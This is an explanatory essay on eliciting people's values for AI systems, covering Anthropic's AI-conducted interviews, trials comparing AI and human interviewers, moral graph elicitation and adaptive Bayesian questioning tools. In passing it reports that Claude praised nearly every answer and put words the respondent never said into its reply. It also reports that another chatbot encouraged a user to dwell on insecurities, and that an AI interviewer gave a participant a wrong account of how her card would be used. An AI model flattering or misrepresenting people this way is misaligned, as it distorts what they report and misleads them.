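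The sample leans towards people who already like AI, since everyone in it was an active Claude user. Nearly half lived in North America or Western Europe. Anthropic's follow-up analysis, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), adds that only people with personal accounts took part. It also cautions that Claude could be wrong about occupations and other traits, which it inferred from passing remarks, and recommends confirming the findings with structured surveys.

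Another survey shows how much the sample and the question can affect the results. Anthropic had 51,993 Americans, in a nationally representative sample from the polling company YouGov, choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing disease was the most common choice, picked by 48%. In the interviews, only 9.4% of people had a hope for society of any kind as their main wish. The magic-wand question was about help in the person's own life, which invites personal wishes, while people in the survey saw curing disease on the list and could choose three hopes. The samples also differed, so the interviews don't show that few people care about curing disease.

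The order of the questions may have affected the answers too. The interviewer asked about people's hopes first, then about what would go against them. Anthropic acknowledges that this could lead people to dwell on tensions, but argues that it can't explain everything, because the link between a hope and its matching fear was much stronger for some topics than for others. That is a fair reply to the idea that the order alone produced the pattern, but the second question could still have a larger effect on some topics than on others. For example, people who have just said they want a companion might easily think of dependence when asked what would go against that hope.

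People may also describe themselves differently from how they act. In the test with 1,250 professionals, Anthropic found that 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentative, meaning they worked on tasks with it. In a separate analysis of Claude conversations, 47% of tasks looked augmentative and 49% looked like AI doing the task outright. Anthropic offers several explanations, including that the two samples differ and that people may edit Claude's output after the chat ends. Choosing between these explanations would require interviews and logs from the same people.

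### When the interviewer is also the product

Claude asked the questions and interpreted the answers, and it was also part of what the study was about. Some respondents addressed it that way. One person in South Korea, who had lost a friend, told Claude that they should have talked to the friend instead of "you". People may soften their criticism when they are talking to its target, or be more candid because they feel they already know the interviewer. The study had no second interviewer for comparison.

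If the same model conducts and analyses the interviews, it can also carry a misunderstanding from the interview into the analysis. Near the end of *anthropic research subject #80,508*, the respondent describes a stressful period when a chatbot encouraged them to dwell on their insecurities, leaving them "in a pretty bad mental space for a few days". Claude replied that this sounded frightening and spoke of "losing your sense of self". The respondent had not said this, and did not correct it. A classifier that reads the whole conversation has to distinguish the respondent's words from Claude's, or it may record a more serious crisis than the respondent reported.

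Claude also praised nearly every answer, calling one a "powerful image" and another "beautifully articulated". Human interviewers also use encouragement, which can help people open up. But praising eloquent reasons may push people to give more of them, which was already the main worry about laddering. After praising the conductor image, Claude kept returning to it, and the respondent had little reason to try another description.

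### The criticism from Penn State

Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), three researchers at Penn State University, argue in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* that Anthropic's tool can collect qualitative data but can't conduct qualitative inquiry, which explores the meaning people give to their experiences. A human interviewer's background affects what people tell her. Somebody who grew up poor, for example, may speak more freely about debt to an interviewer who did too. The interviewer can also reflect on how her assumptions influence the conversation and report this to readers. They say that a language model has no such background and can't reflect in this way, and that it only carries out instructions, whereas a person responds to tone and demeanour as well as words.

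Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. A reader commenting under the article asks what researchers should do instead when a study needs tens of thousands of interviews in dozens of languages. An opinion piece in Times Higher Education, *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, had already attacked an open letter that raised similar objections.

The claim about following instructions seems too strong. No interview guide included the conductor image, yet Claude built several good questions on it. The point about reflection is stronger, though part of the problem is easy to fix. Cotter and colleagues note that Anthropic did not say which prompts or hypotheses guided the follow-up questions in the large study. Publishing these would let readers look for the interviewer's assumptions, even if the interviewer can't examine its own assumptions.

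Their point about tone and demeanour has some experimental support. Ivey and colleagues found that reserved participants were especially uncomfortable discussing sensitive topics, such as discrimination, in detail. They often pressed a report button or left a note afterwards instead of telling the AI interviewer. When somebody objected openly, the interviewer tended to move on. A human interviewer in the same room might have noticed the discomfort without being told.

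People don't necessarily tell a machine less than they would tell a person. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), based on 15 sessions in which participants reflected on their interviews, concludes that automation changes how the interviewer influences the answers, including what people disclose. Some of Anthropic's respondents said they valued AI because it didn't judge them. Joan might tell a chatbot that she scrolls because she is lonely, but tell a human interviewer that she wants to follow the election.

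Keeping such details puts interviewees' privacy at risk. Anthropic redacted identifying details from the 1,250 earlier transcripts it published, but *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Tianshi Li, 2026) showed that at least some of the redacted information was easy to recover.

### AI and human interviewers compared

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a human or an AI interviewer. All the interviews took place by text chat, followed the same guide, and covered times when the student had needed academic help. Two people with some training in interviewing led 21 of them, and a language model with 7 billion parameters, very small by current standards, led the other 20. Gårdhus and colleagues summarise the same experiment in their paper on the AInterviewer platform, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

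| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of interview | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Text from the respondent | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Text per answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| Time to write the next question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Specificity of answers (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance of answers (1–5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |

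The AI interviewer got more than twice as many answers as human interviewers and about 65% more text in a similar time, largely because it types faster. The interview guide also capped the number of questions at 44, and seven of the AI interviews reached that limit. Individual answers were about a third longer with human interviewers, but this difference was not significant after correcting for nine comparisons (p = 0.41).

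With so few participants, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the AI and human interviewers were equally good. Guven and colleagues calculate that human interviewers could still have an advantage of about 0.7 points in specificity, which is a lot on a five-point scale. On the first day the AI interviewer malfunctioned, repeating questions and in one case producing long irrelevant passages, so they discarded its four interviews and revised the system. They kept that day's four human interviews, whose answers were shorter and vaguer than later ones. Excluding those interviews raises the possible human advantage to 0.94 points. Because the results leave out the AI's first-day interviews, they describe its performance when it works and don't account for how often it malfunctions.

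Students could also skip questions. Five of the 20 with an AI interviewer skipped a total of 22 questions, while nobody with a human interviewer skipped any. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less rude, that students may have treated the interview more like a survey, or that the follow-ups had become repetitive. They count the skips against the AI interviewer. But some skips could be an advantage for learning about values, because it is better for a person who doesn't know why something matters to her to skip the question than to invent a reason.

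The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the human interviewers, who had to type and could not use their voices or faces to build trust. Guven and colleagues stress that their results don't show that AI can replace expert interviewers. But their model was far weaker than current models, which might do better.

Gheyi and colleagues found that 91% of the 66 people who completed the software interviews rated the experience positively. On a scale from preferring a human interviewer to preferring an AI, 38% leaned towards the human, 20% leaned towards the AI, and the rest chose the midpoint. The most common complaints were generic questions and too little sensitivity to what the person had said. The sample excluded people who gave up partway, so true satisfaction is probably lower.

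None of these trials tested whether the interviewer had found out what the person valued. An answer can be long, specific and on topic while giving a reason that played no part in the person's choice. Showing each person the interviewer's conclusion and letting them correct it would be an inexpensive improvement. The respondent who had never spoken of losing their sense of self could then have deleted that phrase. In some interviews built around this step, a model drafts a values card, which is a short statement of what the person cares about, and the person revises it.

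## Combining many people's interviews into a moral graph

A values card describes what one person cares about, but a chatbot that advises millions needs a way to combine many cards. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, proposed a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviews people about how a chatbot should answer a difficult request and writes a card for each person. People then judge which cards are wiser, and their judgements link the cards into a network, the moral graph. All three authors belong to the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation. OpenAI, where Lowe worked during most of the project, funded the first trial.

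### Values as patterns of attention

The method takes its idea of value from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who thought that people use values to see some options as noble and others as mundane. On this view, a value is a criterion someone uses to choose and that isn't merely a means to something else. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of picking a restaurant for dinner with a close friend. You might check that it is open and that the two of you could talk intimately there, but only the second criterion reflects something you care about in friendship.

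People can often describe what they pay attention to when they choose, even if they can't easily list their criteria. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore define a value as a set of things a person attends to together when making a certain kind of choice. The person must also consider attending to them part of living well. Slogans and goals don't meet this definition. The slogan "pro-choice" names a side in a dispute, and the goal of getting a child to do his homework describes a result. A chatbot given either one would still lack guidance on what to look for in the person asking for advice.

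Under this definition, one word can also cover several values. One person who values honesty notices doubts about the evidence for a claim. Another notices how a listener could misread the words, and a third notices whether the words feel true to say. They get three different cards, though they might all give the same answer to a survey question about honesty.

### From a contested request to a card

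In the trial, each participant picked one of three requests to ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In the second, a parent asks how to get a ten-year-old to behave when he spends all his time at the computer and refuses to do homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

The interviewer, GPT-4 with special instructions, asks people what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. They often start with a rule or slogan. The interviewer can then ask what good thing the rule protects, when they last chose that way, or what someone they admire would pay attention to. Like laddering, these questions lead from a position towards the reason for it. But asking people what they noticed may put less pressure on them to invent a lofty motive than repeatedly asking why.

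Klingefjord and colleagues published the interview that began with the most ideological answer about abortion, as rated by a language model. The participant wrote that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. When the interviewer asked about her own decisions, she recalled thinking she was pregnant at college. She would have had an abortion, she said, because she was mostly concerned about herself. She had been scared and had not fully considered the outcome. She now looked to the Bible for guidance. Her card, "Religious Adherence", was about helping users keep to their religious beliefs, and it listed four things for ChatGPT to attend to:

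- situations in which the user's beliefs guide their decisions
- feelings of loyalty and blessing when following religious principles
- actions that fit the user's beliefs
- consequences of not following those beliefs

Before showing anyone a new card, the software searches for existing cards with similar lists. If GPT-4 judges that two lists would direct someone's attention to exactly the same things, the participant sees the existing card and rates how well it fits. Otherwise the new card joins the pool. About 485 people in the trial reached the point of having a card, and the pool ended with 85 cards, so the average card represents nearly six people.

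### From cards to arrows

Klingefjord and colleagues ask people to compare cards for wisdom rather than picking the most popular card, because they think people's values improve as they meet new situations, and a popularity vote would favour the average over the best. Card A is wiser than card B in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there. A might clarify what really mattered about B, or balance B against another concern. The second idea comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. For example, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Full-Stack Alignment* that respect for the other person can explain when honesty should come before tact and when it shouldn't.

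Few people could apply this definition to two bare lists, so GPT-4 writes a story about someone who used to base their choices on one card and now bases them on the other. It first works out what both cards are really about, then what the person has understood about the first card, and finally how each item on the old list changes. In one story, a person who wanted to instil discipline for the sake of achievement and personal growth realises that curiosity can be a stronger motive for both, and so tries to ignite curiosity instead.

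Each participant reads three stories and judges whether the person in each one became wiser. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, a 2023 report on the trial, participants could also answer that the person had become less wise, that the two cards were separate concerns, or that they were unsure. A pair of cards gets an arrow if most participants see a gain in wisdom, few see a loss, and the answers are not too scattered. For instance, participants saw no gain in moving from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment, so no arrow connects those two cards. Each arrow applies only in a stated context, such as when a user is in distress.

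### How the graph produces a winner

Suppose Joan asks a chatbot how to stop reading the news past midnight. A hundred people have produced three cards for the context "when someone wants to change a habit". Someone using the "Firm limits" card attends to rules Joan could keep and the pride of keeping them. With "Finding the reason", they attend to what she hopes to get from the feed, and with "Meeting the need", to ways she could get the same thing earlier in the day. All hundred people judge the three possible moves.

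| Move in the story | Wiser | Less wise | Separate concerns | Unsure | Arrow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm limits → finding the reason | 74 | 8 | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| Finding the reason → meeting the need | 68 | 10 | 12 | 10 | Yes |
| Firm limits → meeting the need | 41 | 33 | 14 | 12 | No |

Klingefjord and colleagues rank the cards with PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. A card's score is the share of time a hypothetical reader would spend on it while moving between cards. She starts at a random card. At each step, she follows an arrow to a wiser card with probability 0.85, the conventional setting, and otherwise jumps to a random card. If a card has no arrow leading away from it, she always jumps.

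Each card gets the same share, x, from random jumps. No arrow points to firm limits, so its score is x. Finding the reason gets x plus 0.85 of the firm limits score, or 1.85x. Meeting the need gets x plus 0.85 of the score for finding the reason, or about 2.57x. The three scores must add up to 1, so x is about 0.18. Firm limits therefore scores about 0.18, finding the reason about 0.34, and meeting the need about 0.47, the highest of the three.

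If the same hundred people had voted for their favourite card, 52 might have chosen firm limits, 30 finding the reason and 18 meeting the need. Firm limits would have won with a majority, and meeting the need, the graph's winner, would have come last. Both results could come from sincere answers. Of the 74 people who saw the move away from firm limits as a gain, at least 26 would have voted for firm limits as their favourite.

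The example also shows a weakness. When people compared firm limits with meeting the need directly, they were too divided for the graph to include an arrow between them. The ranking still puts meeting the need far ahead, because PageRank chains the other two arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes judgements of wisdom can be chained. They think the assumption holds for at least one step but needs more research.

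### The trial with 500 Americans

The 500 participants matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation, and the median participant finished in 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows.

In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and about 75% had gained respect for the other participants. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies of 300 people each on Pol.is, a platform where people submit statements and vote on each other's. The moral graph process scored higher on every relevant question. Some of that advantage may come from the interview, since Pol.is has no interviewer to show interest in what people write and thank them for it.

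Most participants (89%) thought their card had ended up in a fair position, even if it had not won. They based this on their own card, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, not on the whole graph. An appendix to the paper describes the 89% differently, as the share of people with a losing card who endorsed the winning card ahead of their own. These are separate questions, because someone can accept that a result is fair and still think it is wrong.

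Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the graph would give more weight to expertise without anyone choosing the experts. They used a language model to find 60 interviews in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common card in these interviews was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of them (about 13). As more people voted, this card rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes.

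That is the hoped-for pattern, but it is only one card on one question. Most participants with this experience produced one of 19 other cards, so the rise of "Informed Autonomy" doesn't show that experience in general raises a card's rank. The card may have risen because it appeals to Americans who have never faced the decision. A better test would compare the ranks of all 20 cards with the ranks of cards from people without the experience.

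### A chatbot trained on the graph

Participants in the trial approved of the process and the cards, but none of them used a chatbot trained on the graph or saw the advice it would give. The Meaning Alignment Institute expected satisfaction to fall once moral graphs had real consequences that some people disliked. The trial also left open whether the method works outside the United States, and whether a chatbot should attend to the same things as a human adviser.

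Klingefjord's funding proposal, *Wise AI*, described the Meaning Alignment Institute's plan to train an open model and have crowd workers evaluate it. He warned that a moral graph might have to be bigger than expected to improve much on existing methods. The institute then trained *WiseLLama-8B* (2024) on synthetic conversations. For each question, a language model worked out what deserved attention and wrote an answer based on it. WiseLLama's answers are easier to inspect because tags mark which consideration inspired each passage. But the considerations came from a language model's reasoning instead of the votes of the 500 participants, so even excellent results from WiseLLama would reveal little about the participants' graph.

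In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues still listed as an open question whether values gathered this way can reliably guide an AI agent in ways its users would endorse. Klingefjord has since found something similar to values cards in the document Anthropic wrote to describe Claude's character, which breaks honesty into seven components. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* (2026), he welcomes the detail but objects that the document has no formal account of how values relate to one another or how to revise them.

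### Wisdom or popularity

Each arrow depends on a majority of voters, but Klingefjord and colleagues can reply that the graph measures something other than popularity. Voters judge whether a change was a gain, so they can endorse a card they would never have thought of themselves. They also mostly agreed about which way the arrows should point. In the 2023 report, 71 possible arrows had enough votes to consider, and the Meaning Alignment Institute dropped only two over disagreement about direction.

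However, GPT-4 had already grouped together cards that could plausibly be wiser versions of each other, and had written the stories so that each move looked like learning. Voters might agree because they share a sense of what is wise, or because the story was persuasive and no one argued the other side. Researchers could test this by asking GPT-4 to write an equally good story about the reverse move and showing it to different people. If a majority also saw that move as a gain, the story would explain most of the agreement. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people, and hope to replace the generated stories with real ones from users' conversations.

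The stories can also change people's beliefs about facts. Whether curiosity motivates a child better than discipline is partly a question of psychology, so a voter who accepts the story's claim about it may not have changed her values. Klingefjord and colleagues count noticing new aspects of a situation as moral learning, which is reasonable when those aspects are real. But if GPT-4's story is wrong about children, the resulting arrow in the graph points the wrong way, even if people voted carefully.

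### Who writes the card

The participant with the "Religious Adherence" card never mentioned loyalty or blessing in her interview. GPT-4 may have added these words, or they may have come from another participant's card when the software removed duplicates. The card also left out her comment that she now thinks about how others would feel. She still replied "Yes exactly" when the interviewer asked if the card was accurate.

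In a talk also titled *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord says that a card's title and summary are generated and not very important, and that the list of things to attend to is the part that matters, but here the doubtful words are in the list. Other evidence does support Klingefjord and colleagues. Participants can keep editing their cards, and 95% of those asked felt well represented by the card they had after duplicates were removed. People who began with slogans felt as well represented as everyone else.

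Edelman and colleagues raise a similar worry about methods that record values as free text. They write that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to tell what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. They think a structured format helps. Such a format can keep slogans out, but it can't show who supplied each item on the list. Linking each item to the participant's own sentence would make additions easy to spot.

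Another result raises the possibility that people approve of cards too readily. Participants saw a mix of cards, some written for the request they had chosen and some for the other two, and selected those they thought would be wise to apply to their own request. They selected 38.2% of the cards written for their request and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations. But the cards might be broad enough to fit almost anything, and the software had favoured cards that resembled the participant's own.

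### Whether the losing side should accept the result

A moral graph has two advantages over an ordinary vote for someone on the losing side. She can read a reason for preferring the other card and decide whether it persuades her, whereas in an ordinary vote she would learn only that more people disagreed with her. Her own card also stays in the graph and could win in a different context. But if the reason doesn't persuade her, she has still been outvoted.

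The participant who called abortion murder is a hard case. The winning card in her part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", is about attending to the user's personal relationship with faith and to the user's own conscience. But if abortion is murder, the user's conscience should not settle the matter. Nobody in the process had to answer her claim, because the interviewer treats it as a slogan and looks for a value underneath it. Klingefjord and colleagues reply that such slogans often protect a value that opponents can recognise, and that many apparent conflicts disappear once people see it. But the Meaning Alignment Institute concedes that some rules have no underlying value, in which case the interviewer tends to find something else that matters to the person.

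She also told the interviewer three times that she accepted her card only for Christians. The interviewer replied that the card would guide ChatGPT's conversations with her specifically. That was wrong, since the institute's stated goal was a single model for people of every ideology and culture. Her agreement is therefore poor evidence that she would accept the graph.

Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some disputes are about power and that no values card will reconcile the two sides. They expect these disputes to appear in the graph as cycles, in which each card is judged wiser than the one before until the arrows lead back to the first. The trial produced one small cycle, and they ignored its arrows when ranking the cards. For larger cycles, they suggest an ordinary vote or separate personalised models.

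## Tools that choose the next question

A model personalised to Joan has to learn her values from Joan herself, but she won't fill in a 57-portrait questionnaire every time she installs an app. Adaptive elicitation shortens the process by using her earlier answers to choose the next question. A human interviewer makes this choice by judgement, while most adaptive tools calculate which question should provide the most information.

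### The loop

The tool starts with a probability for each hypothesis about what the person values. It generates candidate questions and scores each one by how much the answer should reduce the uncertainty over these hypotheses. It then presents the question with the highest score, uses the answer to update the probabilities, and repeats the process until a stopping rule ends the session.

The update follows Bayes' rule:

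P(h | a) = P(a | h) · P(h) / P(a)

Here h is a hypothesis and a is an answer. P(h) is the probability the tool assigns to the hypothesis before the answer, and P(h | a) is the probability it assigns afterwards. P(a | h) is the probability of the answer if the hypothesis is true, and the answer model is the set of P(a | h) values. P(a) is the probability of the answer averaged over all the hypotheses.

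The usual score is expected information gain:

EIG(q) = H(h) − Σ P(a) · H(h | a)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when one hypothesis is certain and 1 when two hypotheses are equally likely. The score is the current uncertainty minus the expected uncertainty after the answer. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits this score to Lindley, who proposed it in 1956.

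Suppose Joan's phone has to choose her default settings, and it starts with a 50% probability that she puts privacy first and a 50% probability that she puts convenience first. It could ask whether she would turn off location tracking even if her maps got worse, or whether she reads privacy policies.

| Question | Yes if privacy comes first | Yes if convenience comes first | Uncertainty left | Expected gain |
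|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off tracking? | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Read the policies? | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |

The phone asks about tracking, and Joan says yes. The probability that she puts privacy first rises to (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 90%. Another equally reliable question would now yield only 0.21 bits on average, because Joan will probably say yes again. If she does, the probability rises to 98.8%, and a third such question would yield 0.03 bits on average.

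### When the answer model is wrong

Suppose instead that people say yes to the tracking question 80% of the time whatever they value, because they tend to agree with whatever a settings screen suggests. Joan's yes is then equally likely under both hypotheses, so the belief should stay at 50%. The phone still reports 90%, because it assumes the probabilities of a yes are 0.9 and 0.1, and a single yes can't show that they're wrong. A second yes to a question with the same flaw raises its estimate to 98.8%, and by its calculation, further questions would then add little.

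The developer is more likely to detect the problem than the phone is. The answer model predicts that half of all users will say yes, and 80% do. But the developer could also conclude that 87.5% of users put privacy first, which would explain the result without any change to the answer model. A question worded the other way round would help to decide between the two explanations. People who agree with everything would also say yes to leaving tracking on for better maps, while people who put privacy first would mostly say no.

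### From decision analysis to GATE

Decision analysts were asking adaptive questions long before language models existed, because they can't recommend an option without knowing how much a client wants each outcome. In 2000, Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr published a Bayesian method for this in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. Two years later, Craig Boutilier described elicitation as a sequential decision problem, in which the person's preferences are hidden and each question is an action that reveals part of them. Machine learning researchers developed similar methods, called active learning, which usually choose examples from a fixed pool for people to label.

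Language models made it possible to write new questions during the conversation. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, called this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They recruited 388 people for three tasks: which online articles a person would want to read, when (if ever) it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. With some participants, GPT-4 spent five minutes asking yes-or-no questions, asking open questions, or inventing cases for them to judge. For comparison, others wrote a paragraph describing their preferences or labelled existing articles. GPT-4 then read each person's responses and estimated how they would judge new cases.

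The yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in all three tasks, though the bread task had too few participants to establish a difference. Across all question types, GATE led to better predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing. The questions may have helped partly because people don't foresee the cases that will come up. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

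GATE prompted GPT-4 to ask something informative and easy to answer, without using explicit probabilities or scores. Li and colleagues suggested that later systems could combine free-form questions with explicit measures of uncertainty, and several have since done so.

### Scoring the questions a language model writes

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, divide the work between a language model and ordinary arithmetic. The model proposes hypotheses and questions, and estimates how probable each answer would be under each hypothesis. A program then computes the expected information gain. It uses an equivalent formula that is easier to work with when there are only a few possible answers:

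EIG(q) = H(a) − Σ P(h) · H(a | h)

The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second is how unpredictable it would remain even given the truth about the person. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game of 20 Questions about celebrities. "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits. Whether the celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as unpredictable, but knowing who the celebrity is would hardly help to predict the answer, so that question scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits.

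Both terms of the formula improve accuracy. GPT-4o identified 45% of the celebrities when it asked questions of its own choosing, and 50% when it was told to pick the most informative of the program's candidate questions. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer raised this to 64%, and using the full formula raised it to 86%. The program also had to discard hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers, because GPT-4o kept proposing them.

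The formula also helped in a test closer to values, where the tool asked 200 simulated users five questions each about their taste in films. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer did no better than letting the model choose questions without a rule. This makes sense, since an answer about taste can be hard to predict just because the person has no settled view.

A language model gave the answers in all these experiments. In 20 Questions, the method kept its advantage when the questioner and answerer were different models, which is some evidence that the answer model doesn't have to be exact. But two language models may resemble each other more than either resembles a person like Joan.

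Other researchers train the questioner instead of scoring its questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) started with complete profiles of people's tastes in films. They removed one fact at a time, from the most specific to the most general, and trained a model to ask the question that would restore each missing fact. The model learned to start with genres and move on to details such as directors. The test used a simulated user that replied "I don't know" to anything the profile didn't cover, so it could not reward the model for discovering a concern that nobody had written down.

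*GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) combines conversation with Bayesian question selection to recommend investment portfolios. In simulations, it gave better recommendations after a few questions than the alternatives, including a language model used on its own.

### Five questions for a new user

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, February 2026) presents CAPE, a tool that first learns how preferences correlate from the complete profiles of other users. When a new user answers a question, CAPE updates its predictions about all their other preferences, including ones it never asks about.

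The preferences concerned how an AI assistant should explain its answers. For example, CAPE might ask about humour next if a user wants a conversational tone, or about formal definitions if she rejects that tone. CAPE could ask about 15 preferences in each task, but a typical user cared about only two to four. After five questions, a language model wrote an answer to suit the user's predicted preferences. The researchers scored this answer on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences.

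| Method | Questions asked | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |
| Average profile of other users | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |

Bose and colleagues emphasise their comparison of CAPE with a model trained by reinforcement learning, which learns to ask questions by trial and error. CAPE averaged 80.8, compared with 68.5 for the trained model. The trained model often asked everyone the same questions, and in mathematics it never changed its next question in response to an answer.

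The middle row, which gives everyone the average profile, is a harder test for CAPE. It scores 75.5 without asking anything, so five questions add only about five points. Most of that gain comes from the learned correlations rather than from choosing questions well. Five questions picked at random closed 21% of the gap between the average profile and full knowledge, and five picked adaptively closed 24%. Bose and colleagues calculate that adaptive selection saves about one question per user. All the users were simulated, and real users would answer less consistently.

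### VISTA and the decision to stop

In October 2026, *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues) applied the loop to people's real answers about their values. It used World Values Survey responses from 5,652 people in the United States and Britain, covering subjects such as religion, politics, immigration and trust. It turned nearly every item into a choice between two statements, such as that religion is important in the person's life or that it is not.

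A model trained on 3,956 of these people learned to summarise anyone's answers as 32 numbers, with an uncertainty estimate for each. The numbers are not labelled as particular values, such as "benevolence" or "security". A second model converts them into activation steering, so that a language model answers as the person would. Xu and colleagues found that the steering differed between people mainly along a scale of religious traditionalism.

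VISTA chooses the question whose answer should reveal most about the person's answers to other questions. Reducing uncertainty about the 32 numbers themselves is a different goal, since some of them may hardly affect any answer. VISTA stops when the best remaining question scores less than a set fraction of the first question's score. If that fraction were one tenth, Joan's phone would have stopped after two yeses, because the next question's 0.03 bits is less than a tenth of the first question's 0.53.

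Xu and colleagues tested this on 848 people whose answers were not in the model's training data. VISTA stopped after an average of 8.1 of the 131 questions. By then it had achieved 93.5% of the improvement in accuracy expected from asking all 131, and continuing to ten questions did not improve accuracy significantly. The standard method for adaptive tests, which exam boards also use, stopped after 6.7 questions with 31.2% of the improvement, or 42.2% with the best stopping threshold. It places each person on a single scale, which suits ability in a subject better than it suits a set of values.

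However, the results imply that using the whole questionnaire makes predictions only about three percentage points more accurate than knowing nothing about the person. VISTA's lead over the best version of the standard method was about 51% of that improvement, or 1.65 points. VISTA also did less well on PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans about their worldviews and their opinions on medicine, science and risk. When it stopped after a quarter of the questions, it had achieved 62.5% of the improvement, statistically indistinguishable from the standard method's 58.3%.

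A stopping rule like VISTA's ends the questions when the tool predicts that further answers would change little. That prediction comes from the same answer model as everything else, so the rule can't detect when the model is wrong. The phone that misread Joan's two yeses would stop at the same point as one that read them correctly. Xu and colleagues caution that survey answers are not behaviour, and leave open whether their profiles would help with concrete dilemmas.

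### What is worth knowing

A question can provide a lot of information that nobody needs. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a recruiter who could ask a candidate whether she would relocate or whether she prefers coffee to tea. Either answer can provide one bit of information, but only the first is likely to matter to the recruiter. Decision analysts avoid this problem by valuing information according to its effect on a decision, an approach De Lima and Yang trace to Howard in 1966. If Joan's phone would recommend the same settings whether she puts privacy or convenience first, the tracking question provides 0.53 bits of information but has no value for the decision.

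Language models don't always recognise such cases. In *Ask, Relax, or Act*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave several models 4,320 tasks, such as choosing an apartment for a group when one person's preference is partly unknown. If the same apartment is best either way, the model should choose it without asking. GPT-6 Astra made the right type of decision in 92.6% of tasks, but 303 of its 321 errors came in tasks where it had no need to intervene. The instructions were part of the cause. A further test paired tasks that looked alike but differed in whether the model needed to intervene. Astra got both decisions right in 76.7% of pairs, and in 98.3% once the prompt spelled out what each response had to contain.

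A value profile is harder to handle this way because it may have to serve many decisions that nobody has specified yet. A developer might then let a language model judge what is worth asking, but De Lima and Yang show that these judgments depend a lot on the model. They had 11 openly available models judge whether each of 142 arguments was worth pursuing for an interviewer interested in each of 71 controversial topics. The correlations between pairs of models were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6.

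These differences added up over simulated interviews. At each of 100 steps, a model chose one of seven views to ask about, and a virtual coin toss decided whether the respondent held it. Phi-4-mini, a small model, covered 23 topics on average, while a version of Qwen2.5 covered 45 and random choice covered 33. The models had no instruction to prefer breadth or depth. They also didn't reliably become less likely to ask about views similar to ones the respondent had already confirmed, unless the prompt told them that repetition was less valuable.

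The simulation left out the wording of questions and real people's reactions to them, and it can't show which model's choices were better. But it suggests that two tools could produce quite different profiles of Joan just because their developers chose different models. One tool might ask detailed questions about her views on privacy and none about sleep. Computing expected information gain wouldn't completely prevent this, because in systems like BED-LLM the language model still proposes the hypotheses and the questions.

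### Why an efficient question can miss a value

Tools like CAPE and VISTA ask fewer questions by relying on how people's answers are usually related. In the World Values Survey, religious traditionalism tends to go with opposition to immigration, so an answer about religion also changes the prediction about immigration. This makes the prediction more accurate for most people but less accurate for a devout person who welcomes immigrants. An efficient tool is also less likely to discover the mistake, because it treats the immigration question as mostly answered. On PrimeX, tailoring the language model to the person lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on questions where that person agreed with the majority, though gains on other questions outweighed the loss.

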